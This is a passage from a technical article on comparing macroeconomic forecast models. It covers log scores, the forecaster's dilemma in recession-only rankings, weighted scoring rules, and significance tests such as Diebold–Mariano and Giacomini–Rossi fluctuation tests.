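In the calm years, the housing version's forecasts of the level of output eight quarters ahead were 2.9 percent too low on average, and those of the model without frictions were 0.3 percent too high. In the crisis, the housing version's forecasts were 4.0 percent too high and the other model's were 6.8 percent too high. The housing version's forecasts were about 3 percent lower than the other model's in both periods, so its smaller error in the crisis came from forecasts that were consistently lower, which happened to be closer to the truth when output crashed.

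One quarter ahead, by contrast, the housing version's output forecast was 0.4 percent below its rival's in the calm years and 0.9 percent below it in the crisis. For hours worked, the difference widened from 0.4 to 1.0 percent. The model lowered its forecasts when the crisis arrived, so the housing data probably helped. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since by 2014 it was well known that the trouble had started in housing.

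A forecaster who always expects low growth will beat a neutral rival in every slump. When a model gains in a recession, it is therefore useful to check whether its forecasts were just as far below the rival's in calm years. If they were, the gain is little evidence that the model can detect recessions.

### Flexible shocks

Some models assume less than DSGE models do about both the economy and the shape of the shocks. In the VARs of Huber and Koop, each quarter's shock comes partly from one of several normal distributions, and the data determine how many there are. In a seven-variable version estimated on the whole sample, four were enough. One covers most quarters. A second, with much larger shocks, appears in the early 1970s, around 1980 and in the financial crisis. The other two appear only in the pandemic.

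Like the outlier model, this one allows for very large shocks even in a calm quarter. But its estimates can reflect only the surprises in its estimation sample, so the two pandemic distributions could not have helped it forecast the start of the pandemic.

The benchmark is a 28-variable VAR with normal shocks and stochastic volatility. From 1977 to early 2022, the versions with 4, 7 and 28 variables all beat it in joint forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, both one quarter and one year ahead. The 7-variable version did best. Most of the lead came from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the 4-variable version beat the benchmark.

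They conclude that small, simple models are good enough in normal times. Kolasa and Rubaszek's simplest model did score best in the calm years, but Amisano and Geweke's best model from 1985 to 2007 was the VAR, which had far more parameters than its rivals. Across these studies, the number of parameters is a poor guide to which model will do well in calm years, and the width of the forecasts is a better one.

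### Flexible responses to the past

A tree-based VAR instead relaxes the assumption that each variable responds linearly to past data. It adds up many small decision trees that split the data at thresholds, such as a given unemployment rate. Higher unemployment can then have a large effect in a slump and almost none in a boom.

*Bayesian Nonlinear Regression using Sums of Simple Functions* (Huber, 2023) compares a tree-based VAR, the benchmark, with a faster model that replaces the trees with simple functions moving between two levels. It scores joint forecasts of unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate one quarter ahead, from 1990 to 2019. With 79 variables, the faster model led by an average of 0.28 log points a quarter, or about 34 over the 120 quarters. Its cumulative lead shrank slightly in 2008–09 and otherwise grew fairly steadily. The 3-variable version's cumulative relative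 score also fell slightly in 2008–09, while the 23-variable version's rose.

That result depends on the number of simple functions. Huber chose 40 for the chart because that number had performed well over the same evaluation period, so a forecaster in 1990 could not have known to choose it. With 25 functions, the 79-variable model would have finished about 11 log points behind the tree-based VAR, and with 10 it would have finished about 23 behind.

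Huber's study compares two flexible models, so it doesn't show how either would do against a linear one. On that question, Huber reports only that in earlier work the tree-based VAR often beat a linear VAR with stochastic volatility and never lost to it by much. The 2020 nowcasting study whose flexible model gained before the pandemic and again during it also used trees. Together these results suggest that trees need not forecast much worse than linear models in calm years, although Huber's evaluation period stops just before the pandemic.

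Another alternative to the usual VAR lets volatility affect the centre of the forecast, so a rise in uncertainty can lower expected growth as well as widen the range around it. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* applies such a model to 20 US variables, using data from 1960 to 2024, and compares it with a standard stochastic volatility VAR.

The study mainly compares a dynamic version, in which the common factors carry over from one quarter to the next, with a static version, in which they do not. The dynamic version did better in the 2008 financial crisis, and the static version beat the benchmark models in the pandemic. A likely reason is that the financial crisis lasted more than a year, while the collapse of spring 2020 reversed within a quarter. But these are only two episodes with different winners, and a forecaster who chose a version based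 on 2008 would have entered the pandemic with the dynamic one.

### Skewness, and a table with very large numbers

Recessions are usually sharper than booms, so a forecast may need a longer tail on one side. In *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) let this asymmetry change over time and directly affect the economy in their model. Their US data begin in 1875 and cover inflation, a corporate bond spread and growth in gross national product (GNP). The first forecasts use data up to the end of 1974, and the last use data ending in 2021. The forecasts run up to eight quarters ahead.

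Two restricted versions of the model serve as comparisons. In one, volatility and skewness change over time but have no effect on growth, inflation or the spread. In the other, changing volatility can affect these three variables, but there is no skewness.

Their results by era include a cumulative log score gain of 1,108.2 for GNP growth in the pandemic relative to the version without feedback, or 221.6 a quarter over five quarters. If these are natural log points, the model gave a typical outcome about 10⁹⁶ times as much density as its rival did. To lose that much through its errors alone, a normal forecast would have to be wrong by about 21 standard deviations in each of the five quarters, or by 47 in a single quarter. That is hard to believe of a rival whose volatility also adapts.

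The discussion of the era results gives no unit, but the paper's table of average scores reports differences in percent. If the era results use the same scale and one percent means 0.01 log points, the pandemic gain is 11.1 log points, or 2.2 a quarter, which is plausible. But on that scale, the gains that Ferreira and colleagues describe as strong for the Great Inflation are small: 0.1 log points for GNP growth, 0.7 for inflation and 1.1 for the spread. Converting any of these figures into odds would be unwise until the scale is certain. Whichever scale applies, the pandemic gain for GNP growth is over 100 times the Great Inflation gain.

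The averages for GNP growth are also unstable. Unlike ordinary log scores, these scores give extra weight to outcomes in the tails. One quarter ahead, the model trails the version without feedback by 29.9 percent and leads the version without skewness by 30.8 percent. Two quarters ahead, it leads the version without feedback by 66.7 percent and trails the version without skewness by 161.8 percent. A few extreme quarters probably dominate these averages. For inflation, the model's gains are much smaller but more convincing, and it leads both rivals at every horizon by 0.1 to 1.3 percent.

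### How much the benchmark decides

Amisano and Geweke estimated a second VAR using the levels of consumption, investment, GDP and wages instead of their growth rates. Because both models are VARs, a reader might expect them to give similar results as benchmarks.

| Period | Factor model against the growth-rate VAR | Factor model against the levels VAR | DSGE against the growth-rate VAR | DSGE against the levels VAR |
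|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1984 | +68.4 | +59.0 | +49.3 | +39.9 |
| 1985–2007 | −27.1 | −7.3 | −25.7 | −5.8 |
| 2008–2011 | −2.7 | +11.3 | +1.8 | +15.7 |

After 2008, the factor model scores below one VAR and above the other. The DSGE model scores above both, by a negligible margin over one and a large margin over the other. The two VARs differ by 14.0 log points in that period, while the best and worst of the three main models differ by only 4.5. Amisano and Geweke dropped the levels VAR, which had the lower score over the whole period, and kept the VAR that was harder to beat.

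The signs of the relative scores are more reliable before 2008, because the other two models lead before 1985 and trail from 1985 to 2007 whichever VAR is the benchmark.

The benchmark matters just as much in Huber and Koop's study. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, their 28-variable benchmark scores 0.219 lower per quarter than the 4-variable VAR with normal shocks and stochastic volatility. The table below uses their averages to compare the flexible models with both.

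| Flexible model | Growth, against the 28-variable VAR | Growth, against the 4-variable VAR | Unemployment, against the 28-variable VAR | Unemployment, against the 4-variable VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables | +0.182 | −0.037 | +0.339 | +0.464 |
| 7 variables | +0.039 | −0.180 | +0.979 | +1.104 |
| 28 variables | −0.188 | −0.407 | +0.058 | +0.183 |

For growth, two of the three flexible models beat the large benchmark, but none beats the small one. For unemployment, all three beat both benchmarks. The 7-variable model's lead of 1.104 per quarter adds up to about 200 log points over 181 quarters. Much of that lead most likely comes from the jump in unemployment in spring 2020, since a normally distributed forecast that misses by 20 standard deviations loses 200 log points in a single quarter.

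## Can models be ranked on recession quarters alone?

Ranking models by their ordinary log scores in recession quarters alone is unsound, because it favours a forecaster who predicts a slump every time. Nobody knows at the forecast date which quarters will turn out to be recessions. Readers ask which model gained most in recessions because charts of cumulative scores often shade those quarters.

A ranking based on recession quarters alone can depend very little on the data. In the running example, the wide forecast scores at least 0.81 log points higher than the narrow one in every quarter of negative growth, even if the narrow forecast matches the true distribution exactly.

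### The forecaster's dilemma

The term "forecaster's dilemma" comes from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015 preprint, published in a journal in 2017). The public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster. A forecaster who expects this has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because after a disaster the exaggeration will look wiser than honest probabilities. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. An appeals court later cleared the scientists.

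Economic forecasters face the same incentive. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, which used the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. Forecasters who were more accurate in the extreme cases tended to be less accurate overall.

Suppose the wide forecast is exactly right, so growth is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and 16 percent of quarters have negative growth. A second, pessimistic forecast always has mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Its log score is on average 1.13 points lower than the wide forecast's over all quarters, but 1.16 points higher over the quarters of negative growth.

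### Why the weight spoils the score

Grading only the bad quarters amounts to multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 if growth is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster believes the density q and reports p. She expects a weighted score of

∫ q(y) w(y) ln p(y) dy.

Write W for ∫ w(y) q(y) dy, which here is the probability of negative growth, and let f(y) = w(y) q(y) / W. The function f integrates to 1, so it is a density, and the expected score becomes

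W ∫ f(y) ln p(y) dy.

The integral is the ordinary log score that someone who believed f would expect from reporting p. Since the log score is proper, this expected score is highest when p = f. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting f instead of her real belief q, and f differs from q unless the weight is constant wherever q is positive. The same argument works for the CRPS or any other proper score. Lerch and colleagues credit the general result to Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan (2011).

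For the on-off weight, f is the forecaster's belief with every non-negative growth rate removed. In the example, that means reporting that a slump is certain. This false certainty makes the density below zero 6.3 times as high, which adds 1.84 log points to the score in every quarter of negative growth. The score in any other quarter would be minus infinity, but those quarters don't count. The ranking is the same whether they are left out or scored as zero.

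In the United States, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates official recessions from income, employment, production and sales as well as GDP, not from one quarter's growth. The argument still holds. Let R be the event that the NBER later calls the quarter a recession. A forecaster graded only on such quarters does best to report q(y | R), the forecast she would make if she already knew R. The distortion disappears only if she does know it. Well into a long recession she may nearly know, so the problem is worst for the first quarters and for long horizons.

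### The extremist

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ and the size of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only that outcomes overall are standard normal. The "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. Extreme cases are the top 5 percent of outcomes, those above 1.64. The paper defines the scores so that lower is better.

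| Forecast | Log score, all cases | Log score, extreme cases only | Censored likelihood score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is far behind over all cases but comes first on the extreme ones. The same reversal occurs with the CRPS and the squared error. The last column relates to one of the repairs described below.

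The perfect forecaster looks bad on extreme outcomes because they are mostly due to chance. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part was on average only 0.67, so the perfect forecast was usually too low. The extremist's forecast was centred on 3.17 on average, which is slightly closer. If nearly all the variation were predictable, the perfect forecaster would win on the extreme cases too. The dilemma is therefore serious for variables that are hard to forecast, such as growth.

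*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket with an accurate forecast of each item's average daily sales. That average is above zero for any item that ever sells, so the forecast will be too high on a day when the item sells nothing. A manager who checks only the items that sold nothing will conclude that the forecasts are biased upwards. Tichy recommends grouping the items by their forecasts and comparing each group's average sales with its forecasts.

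### The same reversal in US data

Lerch and colleagues then used four of the models from Clark and Ravazzolo's study, with real-time data, to forecast US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two were a plain autoregression and VAR, and the other two let both the coefficients and the volatility drift. The table gives their average log scores for GDP growth, and again lower is better. The "weakest tenth" is the quarters when GDP grew by less than 0.1 percent, or about 0.4 percent at an annual rate.

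| Model | One quarter ahead, all quarters | One quarter ahead, weakest tenth | Four quarters ahead, all quarters | Four quarters ahead, weakest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.044 | 1.626 | 1.120 | 2.010 |
| Autoregression, drifting | 0.833 | 2.016 | 1.019 | 3.323 |
| VAR | 1.118 | 2.072 | 1.163 | 2.270 |
| VAR, drifting | 0.997 | 2.031 | 1.257 | 2.409 |

The drifting autoregression scores best over all quarters at both horizons. In the weakest tenth of quarters, however, it trails the plain autoregression by 0.39 log points a quarter at the short horizon and 1.31 at the long one. One quarter ahead, it led the plain autoregression by about 22 log points in total over 106 quarters, despite losing about 4 in the weak ones.

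Some of that loss reflects a real flaw, since forecasts that had narrowed in calm years were too narrow when the crisis began. But the plain autoregression also had wider forecasts in ordinary quarters, and a permanently wide forecast scores well in a slump whether or not the width is justified. Lerch and colleagues note that the autoregression's forecasts widened substantially after statistical revisions in 1992 and 1996. Widening for that reason is not evidence that the model can anticipate recessions.

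Their inflation results are even odder. When scored only on the highest tenth of outcomes, all four models appear to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead.

### Scores that can emphasise bad quarters

It is reasonable to care more about recessions than about the difference between 2 and 3 percent growth. Weighted scoring rules can reflect this priority without rewarding models for exaggerating the risk of recession. They keep every quarter in the sum but score the forecast in less detail in ordinary quarters.

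The censored likelihood score, which Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed in 2011, focuses the comparison on negative growth. If growth is negative, the forecast receives its usual log score. Otherwise, it receives the logarithm of the probability it assigned to non-negative growth. The score remains proper because it is the log score of a forecast that lumps all non-negative values into a single category.

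The same authors' conditional likelihood score evaluates only the shape of the forecast below zero. When growth is negative, the score is the log of the forecast density at the outcome divided by the forecast's total probability of negative growth. In all other quarters it is zero. The score is proper, but it ignores how much probability the forecast gave to negative growth.

Here are the expected scores when the wide forecast is right (higher is better). The "certain slump" forecast is the best report from the algebra above.

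| Forecast | Log score, all quarters | Log score, negative quarters only | Conditional likelihood, all quarters | Censored likelihood, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (correct) | −2.11 | −2.87 | −0.16 | −0.60 |
| Gloomy | −3.24 | −1.71 | −0.21 | −1.26 |
| Certain slump | minus infinity | −1.03 | −0.16 | minus infinity |

Under the conditional likelihood score the doomsayer ties with the honest forecaster, so the censored version is usually the better choice for recessions.

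The third option, the threshold-weighted CRPS, counts only the part of the CRPS that comes from values in the region of interest. With a threshold of zero, it scores the forecast probabilities that growth would fall below 0, below −1, below −2 and so on, in every quarter. Lerch and colleagues applied it to the US forecasts with a threshold of 0.1 percent. One quarter ahead, the drifting autoregression again came first, scoring 0.052 against 0.062 for the plain autoregression (lower is better). Four quarters ahead, it tied for first with the plain VAR.

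*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes free software for these scores and applies it to forecasts of US growth in 2014. Growth was negative only in the first quarter. In the other three, the conditional likelihood score was zero, while the censored score penalized the model by 0.21 to 0.28. Those penalties imply that the model gave negative growth a probability of roughly 19 to 24 percent. Allen also shows how to put the weight on two successive quarters of negative growth, which is closer to the usual meaning of a recession.

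### What weighted scores can't do

A weighted score discards information. Lerch and colleagues explain why this matters using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them uses the sum of the differences in their ordinary log scores, which is the height of the cumulative curve. No test based on a weighted score can be more powerful at the same error rate. In their simulations, tests using the unweighted log score generally identified the right forecast at least as well as tests using weighted scores.

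They then designed a comparison to favour the weighted scores, using 100 observations and two incorrect forecasts that differed only for positive outcomes. When the true distribution had thin tails, the censored score and the threshold-weighted CRPS became better at picking the superior forecast as the threshold rose. When it had a heavy upper tail, their ability to pick the superior forecast fell towards zero as the threshold rose, and they increasingly favoured the inferior forecast, which had thin tails.

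If no outcome falls in the region of interest, the censored score depends only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the forecast with less scores higher. A model can therefore look better at forecasting slumps mainly because none occurred. In the running example, the narrow forecast puts the chance of negative growth at 2.3 percent and the wide one at 16 percent. The narrow one gains 0.15 on the censored score in every quarter of positive growth, or 3.0 over the 20 calm quarters. When growth falls to −3, it loses the full 8.68 and ends 5.69 behind, though it is still 3.31 ahead on the ordinary score.

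The two totals in that example are consistent, because proper scores with different weights can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Someone who uses a weighted score should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, or show the scores for a range of thresholds, as Allen suggests.

Fitting a normal distribution to the simulated forecast also fails here. Lerch and colleagues prove that it makes both likelihood-based weighted scores improper, so studies like Clark and Ravazzolo's can't use it. Allen recommends the weighted CRPS for simulated forecasts because it needs no estimate of the density.

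### Sorting quarters by what forecasters knew

The algebra also points to a repair that needs no new score. The weight did damage because it depended on the outcome. If the grader fixes the weight w before the quarter begins, it comes outside the integral:

∫ w q(y) ln p(y) dy = w ∫ q(y) ln p(y) dy.

Quarters can be sorted by anything known at the forecast date, such as the latest unemployment rate or the forecasts themselves, and forecasters still do best by reporting the densities they believe.

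Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White built a test on this idea in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006). It tests whether anything known in advance predicts which of two models will score better, whereas an ordinary test of equal accuracy tests whether they score the same on average. For example, if the relative score tends to be positive after credit spreads have widened, a forecaster can switch models when spreads widen.

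Anyone who sorts quarters into calm and stressed has to choose a boundary between them. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, estimate it from the data. They model the difference in forecast losses as a function of an economic variable, with a sudden or gradual change at an unknown threshold. They point out that tests which assume constant relative performance may miss differences that depend on that variable. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) extends the approach to many forecasting methods at once. It was written with bank regulation in mind, where a method has to work under specified stress.

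The slope of the yield curve is an obvious candidate for sorting quarters by recession risk. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, estimate the probability of a recession from the gap between ten-year and three-month US interest rates. The gap is observable immediately, whereas the NBER publishes its recession dates about a year late. Averaging the relative scores over the quarters with a high estimated probability would include false alarms, when no recession followed, which a ranking on actual recessions leaves out. A model that always forecasts a recession would score much worse than its rivals in those false alarms.

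### The case for splitting the sample anyway

Many economists report results separately for recessions and expansions because an average over the whole sample can hide that a model improves forecasts in only a few quarters.

Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter made the case for judging models separately in recessions in *Forecasting Output*, a 2013 handbook chapter that compared point forecasts of US growth from 1992 to 2010. In expansions, no model clearly beat a simple autoregression. In recessions, only two forecasts beat it by a statistically significant margin, one from a factor model that switches between regimes and the other from the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters.

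Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, repeated the exercise with monthly indicators for 107 quarters, 14 of them in recession. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, extended it to 216 US series from 1985 to 2018, comparing a five-factor model to an autoregression. One quarter ahead, the factor model had smaller errors for 39 percent of the series in expansions and 62 percent in recessions. A year ahead, the shares were 25 percent in expansions and 69 percent in recessions.

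The table gives some of their results as ratios of root mean squared errors. A ratio below 1 means that the richer model was more accurate than the autoregression. The first two rows come from Siliverstovs and cover forecasts made just after the quarter ended. The last two come from Siliverstovs and Wochner and cover forecasts for one quarter ahead.

| Model and variable | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
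|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve monthly indicators, GDP growth | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Housing starts only, GDP growth | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Factor model, GDP growth | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Factor model, consumer prices | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

These gains matter to users such as a finance ministry, which may accept slightly worse forecasts in good years in exchange for much better ones in a slump. Kotchoni and Stevanovic's model, which adds the recession probability to an autoregression, also has a larger advantage in recessions. Its mean squared error for growth four quarters ahead was 13 percent lower than the autoregression's over the whole period and 27 percent lower in recessions.

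Yet the second row is what we would expect from the dilemma. Judged on recessions alone, the housing model is one of the best single-indicator models in the study. Over all quarters it is no better than the autoregression, and it kept predicting far too little growth after the financial crisis. The factor model's GDP forecasts show the same pattern. The study also reports scores for expansions, so readers can see how much worse these models do outside recessions.

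A forecaster also can't use the recession column to decide when to switch models. Using the factor model in recessions and the autoregression otherwise would beat either model alone, but only for someone who knew which phase the economy was in. Official recession dates arrive a year late, so the forecaster has to choose using a signal available at the time, and the gain will be smaller.

Density forecasts need the same caution. Siliverstovs found that, for forecasts made just after the quarter ended, adding stochastic volatility to the autoregression raised its log score by 0.30 a quarter in expansions and lowered it by 0.23 in recessions. Adding it to the twelve-indicator model raised the score in both, by 0.13 in expansions and 0.14 in recessions. That model predicted growth much more accurately, so its narrower forecasts were penalized less. A rule such as "stochastic volatility loses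 in recessions" would therefore be too broad even for these 14 quarters.

### Reading a shaded chart

Shading the recession quarters helps show how much of a model's lead came from them. The twelve-indicator model with stochastic volatility led the autoregression by about 29 log points over Siliverstovs's whole sample. About 15.5 of these came from the 14 recession quarters and 13.4 from the other 93. The model's advantage therefore depends heavily on three recessions, but it would still be ahead without them.

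A rise in the curve during the shaded recession quarters does not show that one model forecasts recessions better than another, because it may only reflect forecasts that are always low or always wide. Models have to be ranked on the whole curve or, if downturns matter most, on a censored score summed over every quarter.

A chart could instead shade the quarters for which the yield curve had already inverted when the models made their forecasts. Comparing the models on those quarters would be fair.

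## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

If one of two models is true, a lead of 3 log points is strong evidence for the leader. If both are wrong, a lead of 5 can easily arise by chance between models that forecast equally well on average. Tests of average scores account for this chance variation, but they have little power in the short samples typical of macroeconomics, and a single recession can change their result.

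### The Kass and Raftery scale

The best-known scale comes from *Bayes Factors*, a 1995 review article by the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery. It attaches a verbal label to each range of the Bayes factor. When both models issue Bayesian forecasts one quarter ahead, the cumulative lead is the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

| Lead (log points) | Bayes factor | Evidence for the leader |
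|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 3 to 5 | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Above 5 | Above 150 | Very strong |

The original table also lists twice the logarithm, with thresholds at 2, 6 and 10, so readers who use that column have to halve its figures.

The scale can greatly overstate the evidence when neither model is true. Suppose growth is normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.36. The narrow and wide forecasts are then equally far from the truth, so the expected relative score is zero. But the relative score in a single quarter has a standard deviation of 0.98, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of quarters, reaching 6.2 after 40 quarters and 9.8 after 100. The chance that one forecast leads the other by more than 5 log points is therefore about 42 percent after 40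 quarters and 61 percent after 100.

These large leads arise because the Bayes factor compares only two standard deviations, 1 and 2. Data with a standard deviation of 1.36 are improbable under both, and the Bayes factor measures only their relative probability. Small chance variations in the data can then decide which forecast leads. If the average squared forecast error over ten years is 1.5 instead of the expected 1.85, the narrow forecast leads by 5.2.

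Huber and Koop's averages imply a deficit of 4.2 log points for one of their models, which counts as strong evidence against it on this scale. But if the model's quarterly relative scores varied as much as those in the example, their sum over 181 quarters would have a standard deviation of 13, about three times the deficit.

### Testing whether the average scores differ

In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that compares the average gap with its own variability. Let dₜ be the relative score in quarter t, d̄ its average over n quarters, and σ̂ an estimate of its standard deviation. The statistic is

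DM = √n × d̄ / σ̂.

If the expected relative score is zero and n is large, the statistic is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. With log scores, an expected relative score of zero means the two models are equally far from the truth, even if both are wrong.

Amisano and Giacomini developed the test for log scores in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, a 2005 working paper published in a journal in 2007. The test allows almost any method of producing the densities, including Bayesian estimation. Users can also weight the scores to emphasise part of the distribution, but weights that depend on the outcome have the same flaw as grading only recession quarters.

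Suppose growth is 2.5 percent in ten quarters and 3.5 percent in ten others, in no particular order. The narrow forecast gains 0.599 in each quarter of the first group and loses 0.151 in each quarter of the second. The average is 0.224, and every quarter's relative score differs from it by 0.375, so σ̂ is 0.375. The statistic is √20 × 0.224 / 0.375 = 2.68, which is significant.

Now add a 21st quarter with a crash. The table shows the result for crashes of different depths.

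| Growth in quarter 21 | Narrow forecast's cumulative relative score | Average | σ̂ | DM statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 21st quarter | +4.49 | +0.224 | 0.375 | +2.68 |
| −3% | −4.19 | −0.200 | 1.93 | −0.47 |
| −6% | −18.82 | −0.896 | 5.02 | −0.82 |
| −10% | −48.82 | −2.325 | 11.41 | −0.93 |

The crash gives the wide forecast a large lead, but it also raises σ̂. If one quarter's loss K is much larger than everything else, the average is about −K/n and the standard deviation is about K/√n, so the statistic is close to −1 however large K is. In this example, it cannot fall below −1.02. With growth of −6 percent, the posterior odds are about 150 million to 1 in favour of the wide forecast, yet the difference is not statistically significant.

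Both calculations are correct. The Bayes factor shows that a quarter of −6 percent is almost impossible under the narrow forecast. The test shows that one crash gives little information about the average score over many years, which depends on how often crashes happen. An insignificant result is therefore not evidence that the two forecasts are equally good, nor a reason to trust the narrow one in the next recession.

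### Correcting for serial correlation

If a model that does well in one quarter tends to do well in the next, 40 quarters contain less information than 40 independent observations. The usual remedy is to replace the ordinary variance with the long-run variance,

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 × [(1 − 1/M) γ₁ + (1 − 2/M) γ₂ + … + (1/M) γₘ₋₁],

where γ₀ is the variance of the relative score, γⱼ is its covariance with its own value j quarters earlier, and M sets how many lags count (the subscript m in the last term stands for the same number). If consecutive relative scores have a correlation of 0.5 and M is 2, σ̂² rises by half and the statistic shrinks by 18 percent.

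Diebold and Mariano originally included h − 1 lags for a forecast h quarters ahead, because overlapping forecasts share the same shocks. That means no correction for one-quarter-ahead forecasts. But relative scores can be correlated for other reasons, such as badly specified models or estimation on overlapping samples, and a short sample gives only a rough estimate of the covariances.

Whether a gap is significant can depend on which version of the test is used. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), a paper that introduces software for these tests, compares professional forecasters' predictions of current-quarter US growth with a no-change forecast, using squared errors for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The three standard versions gave statistics of 2.79, 2.76 and 2.24, all significant at the 5 percent level. Four alternatives designed for short samples gave statistics between 1.83 and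 2.26, none significant at that level.

The largest of those four statistics, 2.26, is not significant even though 2.24 was. The 2.26 comes from a "fixed-smoothing" test, which includes more lags and uses a higher critical value to allow for the error in σ̂. With 40 quarters and the software's default of M = 9, the critical value is 2.64 instead of 1.96.

Shin and Schor also simulated forecasts that were equally accurate on average. With 75 observations and a horizon of 12 periods, the original test wrongly found a difference in 16 percent of samples, instead of the intended 5 percent. The fixed-smoothing version did so in 5.2 percent. At a horizon of one period, the original test's error rate was close to 5 percent.

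In a second experiment, one forecast was better than the other. Shin and Schor adjusted the tests to have the same false alarm rate. With 75 observations and a one-period horizon, the tests detected the difference in only 9 to 13 percent of samples. With 1,000 observations, which would take 250 years to collect for quarterly data, most of the tests detected it in 71 to 81 percent of samples. A larger difference would be easier to detect, but a test with 75 quarters of data can easily miss a real one.

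### Nested models and expanding samples

The benchmark is often a special case of the model. An autoregression, for example, is a VAR equation with the coefficients on the other variables set to zero. If the true values of those coefficients are zero, the two forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows. The average gap and its standard deviation both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

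The remedy depends on the question. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) distinguishes accuracy "in population", where the forecaster knows the parameters, from accuracy "in finite samples", where she has to estimate them. An economist who wants to know whether credit spreads help predict growth at all is asking about accuracy in population, and needs a test that corrects for estimation error. A central bank choosing between two forecasts is asking about accuracy in finite samples.

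A variable can help predict growth and still make the forecasts worse, because its coefficients have to be estimated. Estimating k extra coefficients on R quarters of data lowers the average log score by roughly k/(2R), or about 0.06 log points a quarter with ten extra coefficients and 80 quarters. If the variable would raise the score by less than that with known coefficients, the forecasts are better without it.

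Giacomini and White's tests, and Amisano and Giacomini's test for log scores, address the second question. They treat estimation error as part of the forecasting method, so they can compare nested models. But they require the estimation sample to stay limited in length, as in a rolling sample. With an expanding sample, the log score lost by estimating the ten coefficients would fall from 0.06 to 0.02 as the sample grew from 80 to 240 quarters, so there would be no fixed average gap to test.

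Many studies use expanding samples anyway. Ferreira and colleagues do so and reasonably warn that their p-values are only indicative.

McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that the test of equal average accuracy is invalid even in large samples if the researcher estimates the models only once. The same estimation error then affects every forecast and never averages out. Re-estimating the models on a rolling window avoids that problem, but neighbouring forecasts share most of their data, so the relative scores can stay correlated for as many quarters as the window is long.

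### Did the lead change over time?

A model that leads for ten years and trails for the next ten can have an average gap of zero. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed tests that follow the whole path. Their fluctuation test calculates the DM statistic in a moving window of m quarters:

Fₜ = (sum of d over the m quarters centred on t) / (σ̂ √m).

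The sum in the numerator is the rise in the cumulative curve over the window, so the test is a formal way to read the curve's slope.

The test uses the largest of many values, so its critical value must be higher than 1.96. An earlier draft, Giacomini and Rossi (2009), *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, gives the 5 percent critical values for different window lengths.

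| Window as a share of the evaluation period | Critical value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.39 |
| 30% | 3.01 |
| 50% | 2.78 |
| 90% | 2.25 |

Suppose a model gains an average of 0.5 log points a quarter for 20 quarters and then loses an average of 0.5 a quarter for another 20, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. Its cumulative curve rises to 10 and returns to zero, so the ordinary statistic is zero. With a window of 20 quarters and σ̂ calculated over all 40, the fluctuation statistic reaches 3.16, above the critical value of 2.78.

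But the correction for serial correlation can undo this result. A long run of gains followed by a long run of losses looks like strong correlation between neighbouring quarters, so with M = 4, σ̂ rises from 0.71 to 1.08 and the fluctuation statistic falls to 2.08, which is no longer significant. If σ̂ is estimated only from the quarters in the window, the result can be significant or not, depending on the formula. Rossi describes a t-test within each window, which measures variation around the window's own average and gives about 4.5. The formula in the 2009 draft doesn't subtract that average, so the steady gain adds to σ̂ and the statistic is about 2.0 with M = 4. A reader should therefore check how a study estimated σ̂ before concluding that a lead was stable.

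Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the expected gap varies over time, the standard Diebold–Mariano test's critical values are too strict, and its false alarm rate is zero in large samples. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend applying standard tests for a break in the mean directly to the score differences.

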